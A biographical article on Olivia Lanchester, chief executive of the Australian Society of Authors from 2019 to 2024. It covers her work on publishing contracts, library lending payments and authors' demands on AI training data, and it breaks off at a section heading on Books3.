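# Olivia Lanchester, former chief executive of the Australian Society of Authors

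## Career from private practice to the ASA and after

Olivia Lanchester is an Australian intellectual property lawyer and cultural policy consultant who led the Australian Society of Authors (ASA), the national professional association for writers and illustrators, from 2019 to 2024. Almost everything published about her concerns that job or follows from it: announcements by the ASA and its partners, trade news, government releases and short biographies. As chief executive, she advocated for authors on publishing contracts, government payments for library books, and the use of books to train artificial intelligence (AI).

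Much of that work involves copyright, the legal right to control who may copy, publish or adapt a work. The work's creator normally owns this right first, and can sell it or grant a licence, which is permission to use the work in stated ways, usually for payment. A novelist who licenses a book to a publisher still owns the copyright, and the licence's terms determine what the publisher may do with it.

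### The Australian Society of Authors

Australian writers had societies before the ASA. The Australian Women's Register, in *Literature*, dates the Fellowship of Australian Writers to 1928 and PEN Australia to 1931. In October 1962 the Fellowship's president, Walter Stone, called delegates from the other societies to Sydney to discuss a national body for professional authors, and the ASA formed the following May. Its first campaign was about royalties, the author's share of each sale. British publishers paid Australian authors 10 per cent on copies sold in Britain but only 5 per cent on copies sold in Australia, which they treated as exports.

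The society began with 64 members, according to AustLit's entry on *Status and Sugar* (2013), a history of the society's first fifty years. In a submission to the federal Office for the Arts in May 2026, the Australian Society of Authors (2026) said it had more than 4,500 members, including novelists, poets, historians, journalists, children's illustrators and writers of school textbooks.

For these members the ASA lobbies governments and gives advice. It also sets minimum rates of pay for authors and illustrators, according to culture360's *Australian Society of Authors*. It helped to set up two bodies that recur in Lanchester's career. The Copyright Agency collects fees for the copying of published work and passes them on to creators, and the Australian Copyright Council explains copyright law to the public. The ASA can also assess members' publishing contracts before they sign them. SCBWI's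 *Partnerships and payments creators must know about* lists this benefit first for children's writers and illustrators. The ASA also runs events where writers pitch their books to publishers and agents.

The ASA is a registered charity with a small budget. CivicGraph's *The Australian Society Of Authors Limited*, a copy of the society's returns to the charity regulator, lists revenue of about A$1.1 million for 2023, the latest year shown. It also lists A$344,000 in government revenue and A$7,000 in donations, apparently for the same year. It does not break down the rest, though membership fees and charges for services presumably make up a good part. Some projects have outside sponsors. The Copyright Agency's *2023 Cultural Fund Projects*, for instance, includes A$24,000 to the ASA for mentorships.

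### Lawyer, editor and legal services manager

Lanchester came to the ASA from the law. *Case Studies* (2025), published by the federal arts funding body Creative Australia, describes her as a former senior intellectual property lawyer in private practice who had also worked as a freelance editor. She edited only briefly, according to *Olivia Lanchester*, a biography from the Small Press Network, an association of small publishers. The published biographies do not name a law firm, university or degree. They also give no dates for either occupation, so the length of her legal practice before the ASA is unknown.

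Lanchester appears to have joined the ASA in 2015, since in July 2024 she counted nine years there, four of them as Legal Services Manager. Her legal work included running the Contract Assessment Service and, according to Creative Australia, writing submissions on copyright and other legal and policy questions. She was also Company Secretary, the officer responsible for a company's legal and governance duties, and still held that post as chief executive when Creative Australia interviewed her. The interview evidently took place in 2020, because she discussed the first months of the pandemic.

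About a year after Lanchester arrived, the ASA lost its federal operating grant. According to NAVA's *Federal Arts Funding*, the Australia Council (now Creative Australia) announced four-year funding for 128 arts organisations on 13 May 2016. The ASA was not among them. Crikey, an Australian news site, reported at the time that the round had cut off five organisations that represent artists, including the ASA, after the government took about $105 million from the council's budget. Four arts administrators told Crikey that the council had meant to judge such organisations by separate criteria but dropped these in the disorder after the cut. The council denied that it had ever had a separate category for them and said it had received more excellent applications than it could fund.

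Juliet Rogers, a former managing director of Random House in New Zealand and Australia, was chief executive in those years. The charity returns show a deficit of $90,542 in 2017, and revenue fell from $974,000 that year to $652,000 in 2019.

### The handover of 2019

On 25 September 2019, the trade news service Books+Publishing reported in *Rogers resigns as ASA CEO* that Juliet Rogers had resigned after four years and that Lanchester would take over when Rogers left at the end of the year. The ASA promised a "seamless transition over the next three months" in its announcement, which the New Zealand Society of Authors published as *CEO Juliet Rogers to leave ASA*. Rogers said in it that having a successor ready had made her decision to leave easy, and Lanchester called Rogers a generous mentor.

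Three months from late September 2019 is late December, so the handover almost certainly happened then, though no public source gives the day. The ASA and others later said Lanchester had been chief executive for five years, but that figure is rounded. She had held the post for about four years and seven months when the ASA announced her departure in July 2024.

The chair changed at about the same time. Chris Pash still chaired the board when it announced the succession, and Nicholas Pickard took over later that year. Pickard served for three years, and the Australian Society of Authors then announced that Sophie Cunningham, a novelist and former editor of the literary magazine *Meanjin*, would succeed him, evidently in late 2022.

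### Chief executive, 2019 to 2024

The Australian Society of Authors gave the fullest account of what changed under Lanchester in the statement it published when she resigned. The ASA credited her with campaigns on library payments and AI and the founding of Authors Legal, a law firm for authors. It also credited her with growth in staff and membership, a new website and database, and federal funding after "8 years of self-sufficiency". The statement is an employer's tribute to a departing chief executive, but parts of it can be checked against public registers.

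A federal grant appears to have funded the website and database. GrantConnect's *Grant Award View* (2022), an entry in the federal register of grants, shows that the government approved $311,234 for the ASA on 25 February 2022 from a fund called Restart Investment to Sustain and Expand. The grant ran from March 2022 to November 2023 and was for a structural upgrade of the society's digital capacity after COVID-19. The entry does not name the website or database, but both fit that description. The ASA later also credited its marketing manager, Lucy Hayward, with overhauling the website, so the work was not Lanchester's alone.

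That grant of $311,234 fell within the claimed eight years without federal money, which run from the lost grant of 2016 to the announcement of 2024. The claim holds only if "self-sufficiency" means going without a regular operating grant. It is also unclear what funding ended the eight years, since the ASA named neither the amount nor the programme. It was not Creative Australia's four-year funding for 2025 to 2028. Books+Publishing's *Creative Australia funds literature organisations and individuals* lists the 14 literature organisations in that programme, and the ASA is not one of them.

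Lanchester, for her part, said that she was leaving the ASA with "strong and stable finances". The charity returns, in CivicGraph's copy, support her up to 2023:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $652,000 | $621,000 | $31,000 | 5 |
| 2020 | $728,000 | $695,000 | $33,000 | 5 |
| 2021 | $833,000 | $683,000 | $150,000 | 4 |
| 2022 | $852,000 | $731,000 | $121,000 | 5 |
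| 2023 | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | $32,000 | 5 |

Rogers ran the ASA for all or nearly all of the first of these years. From then on revenue rose every year and the society never ran a deficit, although the pandemic had closed bookshops and emptied festival programmes. Some of the increase came from government funding. If the $344,000 belongs to 2023, it made up nearly a third of that year's revenue, and the digital grant probably supplied much of it. It is harder to tell how much the ASA's own earnings grew.

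These figures do not show the growth in staff. The ASA had the equivalent of about five full-time employees in both 2019 and 2023. It may have hired in 2024, or more people may have worked shorter hours. Growth in membership is plausible but equally hard to date to Lanchester's years. The culture360 page gives an undated figure of almost 3,000 members, and the figure of 4,500 is from May 2026, more than a year and a half after she left.

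While she ran the ASA, Lanchester was also a director of the Australian Copyright Council and a board member of the International Authors Forum, which brings together authors' organisations from different countries. The public biographies do not give start or end dates for either term, but both were current when Tony Burke, the Minister for the Arts, appointed her chair of the Public Lending Right Committee, which approves payments to authors for library books. The Australian Government's *Appointment of Public Lending Right Committee Chair* refers to the cultural policy of January 2023 as already in place and to Lanchester as chief executive of the ASA, so the appointment falls between that month and early October 2024. The release also mentions industry agreements and protocols she had worked on with the national associations of publishers, booksellers and libraries.

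### Departure in 2024

The Copyright Agency's *Olivia Lanchester to step down as CEO of Australian Society of Authors* (2024) reported on 16 July 2024 that Lanchester was leaving. In the ASA's announcement, she said the decision had been very hard, "but I think after 9 years the time is right". She did not mention a new job, a dispute or a change in her circumstances, and no later source has added to her explanation. She did say it was a good time for a successor to start, with a new national cultural policy in force and a federal body for literature, Writing Australia, about to be set up. She would stay on until the board found a successor, as Books+Publishing's *Lanchester to step down from ASA* also reported.

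Cunningham said that Lanchester was the reason she had wanted to join the ASA's board and had then become its chair. The Copyright Agency called Lanchester a "tenacious, dedicated and successful advocate" and said that it had valued her strategic advice, above all since generative AI became widespread. The agency had worked with the ASA on policy and funded some of its projects, and Cunningham sat on the boards of both, so its tribute is better evidence of Lanchester's standing among allies than of what she achieved against opposition.

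The Australian Society of Authors announced that its board had appointed Hayward, its marketing and communications manager for more than four years, as chief executive after an extensive search, and that she would start on 7 October 2024. Lanchester congratulated her and called her a skilled strategist. The ASA did not publish Lanchester's last day, which was probably shortly before Hayward started.

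Hayward still held the post in November 2025, when Mills (2025), in *A new role*, announced her appointment as chair, replacing Cunningham, and wrote that the membership was growing. The ASA's publications since October 2024, including the May 2026 submission, therefore date from Hayward's time, not Lanchester's.

### Work since the ASA

*Olivia Lanchester*, a biography from the New South Wales writers' centre, Writing NSW, has the most recent list of her roles. It describes her as a cultural policy consultant and intellectual property lawyer, a director of Authors Legal and chair of the Public Lending Right Committee. She therefore kept the committee post after leaving the ASA. She was previously Company Secretary of Authors Legal, and the date she became a director is not public. The biography lists her seats at the Australian Copyright Council and the International Authors Forum as former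 roles.

Lanchester's biography gives years for only two of her roles, chief executive of the ASA and co-chair of the industry group that advised the New South Wales Government on its 2025 Writing and Literature Strategy. The biography is undated, but it mentions that strategy, so it was written in 2025 or later. It lists no clients of the consultancy and gives no start date for the business. No public source dates a further appointment to 2026.

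## Authors' contracts and legal advice

Lanchester reviewed hundreds of publishing contracts for ASA members before she became chief executive, according to the biography that Creative Australia published with her 2020 interview. The interview, part of a set of Macquarie University case studies on selling Australian books overseas, is the fullest public record of her views on contracts. It appears beside the views of Juliet Rogers, her predecessor at the ASA.

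### How a book contract divides rights

An author can license a book's print, ebook, audiobook and film rights separately, and can divide each by territory and language. One publisher might sell the printed book in Australia, another in the United States, and a third might translate it into German. Trudi Canavan, a fantasy novelist who appears in the same case studies, at first had separate publishers in Australia, the United States and Britain. Then the British publisher Little, Brown bought world rights in all languages to her next books. Its London staff then arranged the translations, and Canavan no longer had an Australian publisher as such.

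Most Australian authors start with one local publisher, which usually asks for broad rights. The Australian Society of Authors' *APA updates Code of Conduct following ASA campaign* (2021) describes the common arrangement as an exclusive licence for the whole term of copyright, which is the author's life plus 70 years. It often covers every language, territory and format. While an exclusive licence lasts, nobody but the publisher can use those rights, not even the author.

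For a German edition, a publisher in Sydney will usually grant a sub-licence to a German publisher, which normally pays an advance up front and then royalties once they exceed the advance. The Australian publisher keeps part of this income and passes the rest to the author. These deals can cover more than one country. The project's main report, Creative Australia (2025), notes that Australian sellers commonly include some Commonwealth territories when they sell UK rights to British publishers.

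### The problems Lanchester described

Lanchester found the power of publishers in this system "quite eye-opening". The publisher is only a licensee, yet it decides who else may use the book and on what terms. She doubted that licensees in many other industries had such control over an owner's copyright. She attributed this control to publishers' personal contacts, which overseas sales depend on and most authors lack. A self-published author who wants to sell a book at an international fair has to pay for the trip and negotiate alone.

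Her comparison with other industries was a lawyer's impression, and she gave no figures for it. Her point about contacts has better support from Creative Australia, which said people in the industry knew that a fairly small number of publishers and well-known agents made most of the country's overseas rights sales.

The complaint the ASA heard most often about overseas rights was that they went unused. Authors gave them to a publisher or an international agent who had no experience or contacts abroad, or who did nothing with them. New authors often did not know to ask about a publisher's record. Lanchester said the market was crowded and most books would not sell overseas, so an unsold translation right does not prove neglect. But an author under an exclusive licence cannot try to sell the right another way.

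Agents' agreements had a similar fault. Most were short and broad, and made the agent the author's exclusive representative worldwide. Authors wrote to the ASA because they could not tell what the agent was entitled to handle, or what would happen after they ended the agreement.

She also warned authors to check their share of income from sub-licences, which some gave little thought to or assumed they could not negotiate. She did not name a fair percentage. In a hypothetical example of how much the share can matter, an Australian publisher sells the American rights in a novel for an advance of A$20,000, and the author's agent takes 15 per cent of whatever the author receives.

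| Invented example | Author's share 50% | Author's share 80% |
|---|---|---|
| American publisher pays | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Australian publisher keeps | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Author's share before commission | $10,000 | $16,000 |
| Agent's commission (15%) | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Author receives | $8,500 | $13,600 |

The better share gives the author $5,100 more on the same sale. If an American co-agent took 10 per cent of the advance before the split, the author would receive $7,650 with the lower share or $12,240 with the better one.

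Finally, authors may not receive the money. An overseas publisher or agent is hard to pursue, and in Australia authors are "last to be paid in the supply chain". In 2020, when bookshops had only recently reopened, Lanchester expected small publishers with cash-flow problems to pay authors late, and thought authors very unlikely to receive anything if a publisher went into liquidation. Authors may also be unable to get their rights back. The copyright scholars Yuvaraj and Giblin explain in *Contractual Reversion Rights* (2025) that Australian liquidators must preserve a company's assets, including its publishing rights and earnings due to authors, for its creditors. Unless the contract provides for it, even a willing liquidator may be unable to return the rights.

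### Assessments, templates and principles

The ASA first responded with the Contract Assessment Service, which advised authors which rights to license and which to keep, depending on the publisher's experience in selling overseas. The Arts Law Centre of Australia's *Resources for authors and writers* (2015) already lists a subsidised contract advisory service for ASA members, so the service began before Lanchester joined the ASA or at about the same time.

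Assessments help one author at a time, so the ASA also wrote templates. It drafted an agency agreement it considered fair and discussed it with the Australian Literary Agents' Association, which then had 16 member agencies. The association linked to the template on its website. Lanchester accepted that agents were free to write their own agreements, but hoped that those unsure where to begin would use this one. Several years before the interview, the ASA had also prepared a publishing agreement for the Small Press Network, and some small publishers had made it their standard contract. Neither organisation seems to have published how many of its members use the templates.

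The ASA also joined a campaign to change the terms publishers offer. The International Authors Forum's *Ten Principles for Fair Contracts for Authors* (2016) sets out fair and unfair terms side by side. Several of its principles relate to the problems Lanchester described. Under these principles, contracts should have time limits and clear grounds for ending them, and authors should be able to reclaim rights a publisher does not use. Publishers should pay advances in full before publication and send regular, detailed royalty statements. They should also avoid lump-sum deals that leave the author with no share in a book's success, and should not make authors liable for matters in the publisher's control.

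Lanchester later sat on the forum's board, but no public source credits her with drafting the principles. She promoted them to publishers in the Australian Publishers Association's webinar *Author Contracts*, where she explained why the ASA supported the campaign and described the range of contracts she had seen, "from the good to the ugly" in the association's words. The forum was still teaching the principles in October 2025, when Webb (2025) presented them to authors and publishers in the webinar *Negotiating & Managing Publishing Contracts*.

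### Authors Legal

Authors Legal, which Writing NSW also credits Lanchester with establishing, is a non-profit law firm that the ASA owns outright. The ASA dates the launch to late 2021, but its job advertisement, *Principal Lawyer*, gives 2022. Writing WA, the Western Australian writers' organisation, published a notice titled *ASA Launches Authors Legal* on 8 April 2022. The ASA probably set up the firm in late 2021 and announced it the following autumn.

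The firm advises on agreements with publishers, agents, distributors and ghostwriters, and on copyright and defamation. It does most of its contract work before the author signs, but occasionally takes on disputes. At its launch it served only members of the Australian Society of Authors (ASA). It now advises Australian authors and illustrators generally, and members pay less. Clients pay for contract reviews, which the ASA says are "heavily subsidised". The ASA has not said publicly how much the subsidy costs.

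Victoria Chylek, the firm's first managing lawyer, said in Books+Publishing's *ASA launches Authors Legal* that the firm was needed because authors without an agent struggle to know what is normal in the industry or what a contract will cost them in the long term. Yuvaraj and Giblin cite a 2022 survey in which 79 per cent of British authors said they had signed publishing or production contracts in the previous year without expert advice.

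That explains why authors needed cheap legal advice, but the ASA already ran an assessment service and has not said publicly why it needed a separate firm. The most likely reason is regulation. Authors Legal is an incorporated legal practice, a company that can provide legal services under Australian law, and its principal must hold an unrestricted practising certificate. A separate firm could therefore offer full legal advice, including on disputes, while the ASA remained a membership charity. The firm's lawyers also contribute to the ASA's templates and policy submissions. The ASA has since revised its model contracts for authors and illustrators with the firm's help, adding clauses on AI, and has published minimum recommended royalty rates.

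### Whether contracts protect authors

An author who understands that a contract is bad may still have to sign it. Yuvaraj and Giblin describe a 2023 study by Katherine Day, who surveyed 71 authors in several English-speaking countries. About a fifth were dissatisfied with their contract negotiations, and most of these had accepted the terms despite their concerns. One said the publisher was unhappy that the author had asked a literary agent for guidance. Legal advice and templates do little about publishers' stronger bargaining position, since a publisher with plenty of other manuscripts can refuse to change its terms.

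The best evidence on what Australian authors have signed comes from the ASA's files. In *Are Contracts Enough?*, Yuvaraj and Giblin (2021) examined 145 publishing contracts from 1960 to 2014 that members had sent to the ASA for advice. They recorded which rights each publisher took, for how long, and how the author could get them back, which is called reversion.

| What the contract provided | Share of the 145 contracts |
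|---|---|
| Exclusive rights for at least the whole copyright term | 79% |
| The same, and expressly worldwide | 66% |
| The same, worldwide and in all languages | 44% |
| Reversion when the book goes out of print | 87% |
| Reversion if the publisher goes out of business | 70% |
| Reversion of unused languages or territories | 6% |

The last row supports Lanchester's complaint about unused rights, since only eight contracts gave authors any way to recover them. An out-of-print clause appeared in 126 contracts (87 per cent), but 88 per cent of those clauses depended on whether the book was still technically available. A publisher can keep an ebook on sale, or print single copies on demand, at almost no cost, so a book that nobody buys may never go out of print. Only nine contracts used an objective test. One, from 2014, treated a book as out of print once a year's royalties fell below $100.

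Even when a book qualified, 93 per cent of the contracts with these clauses required the author to give the publisher notice and time to reprint, most often six months. Under one 2011 contract, an author had to wait a year after publication, another year after the book went out of print and a third year after giving notice. Some contracts were badly drafted, including one from 2012 that granted a licence that was both irrevocable and terminable on ten days' notice.

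These figures do not describe Australian publishing as a whole. The authors in the sample had chosen to ask for advice, and the ASA had destroyed part of the archive in 2016 for lack of space. Yuvaraj and Giblin also saw no contracts negotiated by agents, who often keep overseas and translation rights for the author. The latest contract dates from 2014, the year before Lanchester apparently joined the ASA, so the study cannot show whether her templates or advice improved anything. By 2019, authors' organisations in Australia, Britain and the United States reported that all or nearly all major trade publishers had adopted objective tests. The old clauses persisted mainly among academic and small presses.

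The industry responded soon after the study appeared, but the surviving account comes mostly from an opponent, Giblin, in Overland's *Does Australia really need author rights?* A literary agent objected that authors needed no new legal rights because "every single publishing contract" already had an out-of-print clause. In fact, 13 per cent of the contracts in the sample had none, although some of these were for textbooks, where the clause can be unnecessary. Other critics accused Giblin of inventing an author who had sold a book outright for less than $1,300. She replied that the case was real and pointed to a 2008 ASA report on similar practices in educational publishing. Several small publishers promised to check their contracts. The industry's fairer objection, which the study could not test, is that publishers sometimes return rights when the contract does not oblige them to.

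Yuvaraj and Giblin later studied how authors regain their rights in practice, through Untapped, a project that republished lost Australian books. The project team helped authors and heirs seek the return of rights in 46 titles. Some could not find their contracts, and sometimes the publisher could not either. Some publishers resisted returning the rights even though they showed no sign of wanting to reprint the books.

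The study helped to change one industry rule. In November 2021 the ASA announced that the Australian Publishers Association had amended its *Code of conduct* after an ASA campaign, and called the research a catalyst. Lanchester was chief executive at the time, though the announcement does not mention her. Under the code, a reversion clause should now have a threshold that both sides can assess objectively, such as a number of sales or an amount of royalties. But this applies only "where publishers include a reversion clause", and the code does not cover unused languages and territories. It does not bind publishers outside the association or change old contracts. The association's board can expel or suspend a member, but only for harming the industry's interests or bringing the association into disrepute.

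For these reasons Yuvaraj and Giblin want the law to give authors minimum rights whatever their contracts provide. Other countries have such rights; in France, for example, authors can recover their rights if a book has been out for at least four years and has earned them no royalties for at least two, according to *Are contracts enough?*, a Wolters Kluwer summary by the two scholars. The ASA took a similar position under Lanchester, asking a federal inquiry in 2020 to set up a small industry task force to design protections for authors in the Copyright Act, including on reversion. Australia has not adopted such protections, and the ASA did not include contract law among the main requests in its May 2026 submission on cultural policy.

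## Library payments and public support for writers

Under a publishing contract, an author earns money when a library buys a book but not when the library lends it, which it may do for years. Since 1974 the federal government has compensated authors and publishers for this free use in public libraries through the Public Lending Right. The Educational Lending Right, which began in 2000, covers libraries in schools, universities and TAFE (vocational) colleges. According to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement, Public Lending Right Scheme (Payment Rates) Modification 2025* (2025), lending rights are the main way the federal government funds Australian authors.

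### How a library copy becomes a payment

According to the Office for the Arts' May 2026 fact sheet *Australian Lending Rights*, living authors, illustrators, editors, translators and compilers can claim lending rights payments if they are Australian citizens or permanent residents. They must also still earn royalties or something similar from the book, so an author who sold a book for a flat fee gets nothing for its library copies. The book needs an ISBN (the standard number that identifies an edition), a library catalogue record and no more than five eligible creators. Creators and publishers have five years from the year of publication to lodge a claim, and the government does not back-pay them for years they missed.

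The amount paid depends on how many copies libraries hold, not on how often people borrow them. The Office for the Arts explains in *FAQs Australian Lending Right Schemes* that each year's survey uses a sample of libraries to estimate the number of copies of each title. A new book is surveyed in each of the two financial years after its year of publication, then at least every three years while libraries hold enough copies. If the estimate falls below 50, the book earns nothing and is surveyed once more before it drops out. Education Services Australia surveys school libraries each November and uses the results to estimate the number of copies in all the country's schools.

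The Office for the Arts multiplies the estimate by a rate per copy. It divides the result among a book's creators in proportion to their royalties and calculates the publisher's payment separately at a lower rate. Tony Burke, the Minister for the Arts, set these rates for public libraries in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Public Lending Right Scheme (Payment Rates) Modification 2025* (2025). They applied from March 2025 until the government replaced them in May 2026.

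| Estimated copies of the book | Creators, per copy | Publisher, per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,500 | $2.30 | 57.5 cents |
| 1,501 to 2,000 | $2.32 | 58 cents |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | $2.35 | 58.75 cents |
| 10,001 to 60,000 | $2.24 | 56 cents |
| 60,001 or more | $1.75 | 43.75 cents |

At these rates, a hypothetical picture book with an estimated 1,200 copies in public libraries would earn its creators $2,760 (1,200 × $2.30). If the writer and illustrator share the royalties equally, each would receive $1,380. The publisher would receive $690 (1,200 × 57.5 cents). Copies in school libraries earn a separate payment at a separate rate.

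A creator whose books earn less than $100 in total under one scheme gets nothing from it that year. A sole author with one book at the 50-copy threshold receives $115. If two creators share a book with 50 copies, each is due $57.50 but receives it only if their other titles bring their total to at least $100.

The government says these bands direct money towards emerging and mid-career authors, but the rates only partly support this. Creators already received $2.30 a copy for books with up to 2,000 copies under the Federal Register of Legislation's *Public Lending Right Scheme (Payment Rates) Modification 2024* (2024), so the 2025 change gave nothing extra to an author whose book had 1,500 copies or fewer. The biggest increase, 9 cents a copy, went to books with 5,001 to 10,000 copies, whose authors are probably well established. Payments for the most widely held books did fall. If a single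 rate applies to all of a book's copies, as the wording suggests, a book with 10,001 copies would earn its creators about $1,100 less than one with 10,000.

### How ebooks and audiobooks came in

The Public Lending Right did not cover digital formats because of how its rules defined a book. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Public Lending Right Scheme 1997* (2012) excluded electronic books and talking books, along with compact discs, magazines and sticker books. Payments still covered only print in early 2023.

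The ASA campaigned for the government to include digital formats in library payments. The government sets the rates each year to fit the survey results within its budget, so including these formats without more money would have spread the same sum over more copies.

Revive, the national cultural policy of January 2023, promised to extend the two lending right schemes to digital books and provided $12.9 million over four years from 2023–24 to expand and improve them. On 7 March 2023 Burke signed the *Public Lending Right Scheme (Electronic Books and Audiobooks) Modification 2023*, which redefined a book to include electronic books and audiobooks. The 2023 payments still covered only print books, as the Office for the Arts said when it announced them. Payments for digital books began in the 2023–24 round, which included Australian digital material from the previous five years.

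Total payments under the two schemes have grown since then. The later figures in this table come from the Office for the Arts' *Australian Lending Right Schemes* and *Lending Rights*.

| Payment round | Number of payments | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23, print only | More than 17,000 | More than $23 million |
| 2024–25 | More than 17,600 | $28.16 million |
| 2025–26 | More than 17,200 | $28.7 million |

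The total rose by about $5 million between the first two rounds shown. Revive's new money averages only about $3.2 million a year, so either the government did not spread it evenly or some of the increase came from elsewhere. The totals combine digital and print books, so it is unclear how much authors have gained from ebooks and audiobooks. Print books also earned more, because the basic public library rate for creators rose from $2.19 to $2.30 a copy. The number of payments barely changed, presumably because most authors with digital books were already claiming for print.

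### Lanchester's part in the change

The strongest claims about Lanchester's role come from her employer and an ally. When she resigned in 2024, the Australian Society of Authors said she had "spearheaded" its successful campaign on digital lending rights. The Copyright Agency called her representation of authors "key" to the recognition of writers in Revive, including the digital lending right and Writing Australia, the new federal body for literature.

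Better evidence of her work predates Revive. According to the biography Creative Australia published with her 2020 interview, she had coordinated the ASA's advocacy on digital lending rights, among other subjects. She was therefore working on the issue more than two years before the government acted, and she led the ASA when it did.

It is harder to show that her work caused the decision. Neither tribute mentions a meeting, submission or argument that persuaded the government. Publishers also stood to gain, because the schemes pay them. Burke later praised Lanchester as "a passionate advocate for Australian stories" but did not credit her with the change.

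### Chair of the lending rights committee

Burke praised Lanchester when he announced that she would chair the Public Lending Right Committee. The announcement is undated, but the Australian Government's directory entry, *Public Lending Right Committee*, gives her term as 26 October 2023 to 25 October 2027, so he presumably made it around the start of that term. By then, the new definition of a book had been in force for more than seven months. If Lanchester influenced the decision to include digital formats, she did so as a campaigner, and she joined the work of putting it into practice when she became chair.

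Under the rules in force when she started, the committee decided who was eligible under both schemes and approved payments under the public library scheme. The Minister for the Arts said in the announcement that the committee approved payments under both, but according to the Office for the Arts' *Public Lending Right Committee annual reports*, it only advised on educational lending. A claimant who disagreed with one of the committee's decisions had 28 days to ask for a review.

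For almost a year Lanchester chaired this committee while running the ASA, whose members receive the payments. This was a potential conflict of interest, but the government had designed the committee to include interested parties. It also had members representing authors, publishers and libraries, and one each from the National Library and the department. The minister set the rates, so the chair had limited power to raise payments.

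The committee advised on the 2025 rates before they took effect. The government consulted nobody else, on the grounds that the change was minor and technical. According to the explanatory statement, industry representatives on the committee had welcomed the use of several rates. The statement does not record Lanchester's view.

Parliament then replaced the Public Lending Right Act of 1985 with the Public and Educational Lending Rights (Better Income for Authors) Act 2026. According to Books+Publishing's *New bill combines public and educational lending rights* (2026), the bill passed both houses on 14 May 2026 and combined the two schemes under one Act. Until then, educational lending payments had rested on administrative policy, which a government can change more easily than an Act. Tom French, an MP who spoke for the bill, said it also properly recognised digital formats, including books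 borrowed through apps such as Libby.

The Act set up a new Public and Educational Lending Rights Committee, and the Office for the Arts' *Public and Educational Lending Rights Committee* lists Lanchester as chair. Its powers may be narrower than the old committee's. French described its role as advising on how the scheme operates. Under the Federal Register of Legislation's *Public and Educational Lending Rights (Better Income for Authors) Act 2026*, the department's secretary reconsiders disputed decisions, and claimants can then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. Decisions on individual claims therefore seem to have moved from the committee to the department.

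### The wider case for public money

Library payments matter because most authors earn little from writing. On 4 December 2023, Lanchester signed an Australian Society of Authors submission to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. The submission cited a 2022 Macquarie University survey in which authors' income from their creative work averaged $18,200 a year, about half of it from royalties and advances.

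Lending rights add a modest amount to authors' incomes. The Labor politician Josh Wilson (2026), in *Public and Educational Lending Rights (Better Income for Authors) Bill 2026*, divided the total by the number of payments to get about $1,700 per author. This is the average payment, but the average author's total could be higher or lower because publishers receive some of the money and an author can receive a payment from each scheme.

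Lanchester also called for more support beyond library payments. In the 2020 interview she said that literature funding from the Australia Council (now Creative Australia), which is separate from lending rights, had fallen by more than 40 per cent since 2000. She gave no dollar amounts and did not say whether the figure was adjusted for inflation. She wanted more grants paid directly to writers and illustrators, discretionary money for the council to spend where literature most needed it, and training in contract negotiation and pitching books. She feared that talented authors would give up writing because they could not afford to continue.

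She also said there had been "no high level vision for a long time". In May 2020, the ASA had proposed a parliamentary inquiry into the future and sustainability of Australian literature in a submission to the Senate committee on the government's response to COVID-19. In its 2024 list of her achievements, the ASA did not mention such an inquiry, but said she had called strongly for the attention that Revive gave to writers. A new government released Revive almost three years after the proposal, so the two may be largely unrelated.

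Revive also led to Writing Australia, which is part of Creative Australia. According to Creative Australia's *Writing Australia Council* page, the lawyer and author Larissa Behrendt chairs the council that oversees it, and the other members include the children's author Sally Rippin, a bookseller, two publishers and the novelist Christos Tsiolkas, who joined in 2025. Lanchester is not a member. The Minister for the Arts' *Lending rights payments back Australian storytellers* (2026) gives the funding through Writing Australia as $26 million but not the number of years it covers. Lending rights payments in 2025–26 came to slightly more than that.

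Grants and library payments do not set a minimum price for an author's work. The ASA raised this problem in its December 2023 submission to the commission's review of modern awards, which set legal minimum pay and conditions for employees in particular industries and jobs. Most authors are freelancers, so awards do not cover them. The ASA's recommended rates for talks, school visits and articles are voluntary, and members told it that organisations often paid less. A bill then before parliament proposed letting the commission set minimum standards for contractors, but only those who found work through digital platforms. Festivals, schools and magazines usually approach authors directly, so the ASA expected the bill to leave out most authors.

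The ASA asked for a new category of worker, the professional freelance creator, for whom the commission could set enforceable minimum rates. The ASA cited the award for live performers, which sets a minimum payment for each engagement. The proposal covered appearances and commissioned work but not royalties or advances, so it would not have affected about half of the average author's creative income. The ASA also wanted publicly funded organisations to adopt its recommended rates as standard.

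Lanchester has since worked on state policy too, as co-chair of the industry group for the 2025 New South Wales strategy. Her Writing NSW biography does not describe the group's advice, so it does not show how far she shaped the strategy.

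## Consent and payment for books used to train AI

Authors receive a government payment for library copies of their books, but most received nothing when technology companies copied those books to train AI. Generative AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can produce text or images because developers train them on enormous amounts of existing work, known as training data. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by April 2023 the ASA was surveying its members about the technology. AI became a main focus of Lanchester's work during her last eighteen months as chief executive.

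### The ASA's demands in 2023

In July 2023 the Australian Society of Authors (ASA), which Lanchester led, made a submission to a federal inquiry into responsible AI. The society's *ASA raises concerns with Government about risks of AI* (2023) lists the society's demands but does not quote Lanchester.

The ASA wanted AI companies to disclose the works in their training data and to label AI-generated products. It asked the government to support opt-in licensing, under which a company could train on a work only if the copyright owner had agreed. It also opposed any text and data mining exception, a change to the Copyright Act that would let companies copy works for AI training without permission. To protect creators' incomes, it proposed either a levy on AI products or a universal basic income. It wanted human oversight written into AI policy, an expert group on the arts, and coordination with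 other countries so that companies could not move to wherever the rules were weakest.

Opt-in licensing would let authors refuse, but it came too late for books already in the models. A levy could still pay authors for those books, although it would not let anyone refuse. In *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in NSW*, its October 2023 submission to a state parliamentary inquiry, the Australian Society of Authors cited levies on blank tapes as a precedent. Australia's own blank tape levy is a discouraging example, because the High Court ruled in 1993 that it was a tax Parliament had enacted invalidly.

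Neither measure would fully address another ASA concern, that AI would produce fake Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander art. Morrow (2026) pointed out in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity* that much First Nations cultural knowledge is outside copyright.

The ASA also asked the government to heed experts who wanted companies to slow the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, until safeguards were in place. By October it said companies should pause such training. It compared AI tools to new drugs, which nobody may sell before testing their side effects. The ASA did not explain why GPT-4 was the right threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released far more powerful models, and a pause is not among the ASA's main demands in 2026.

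### Books3

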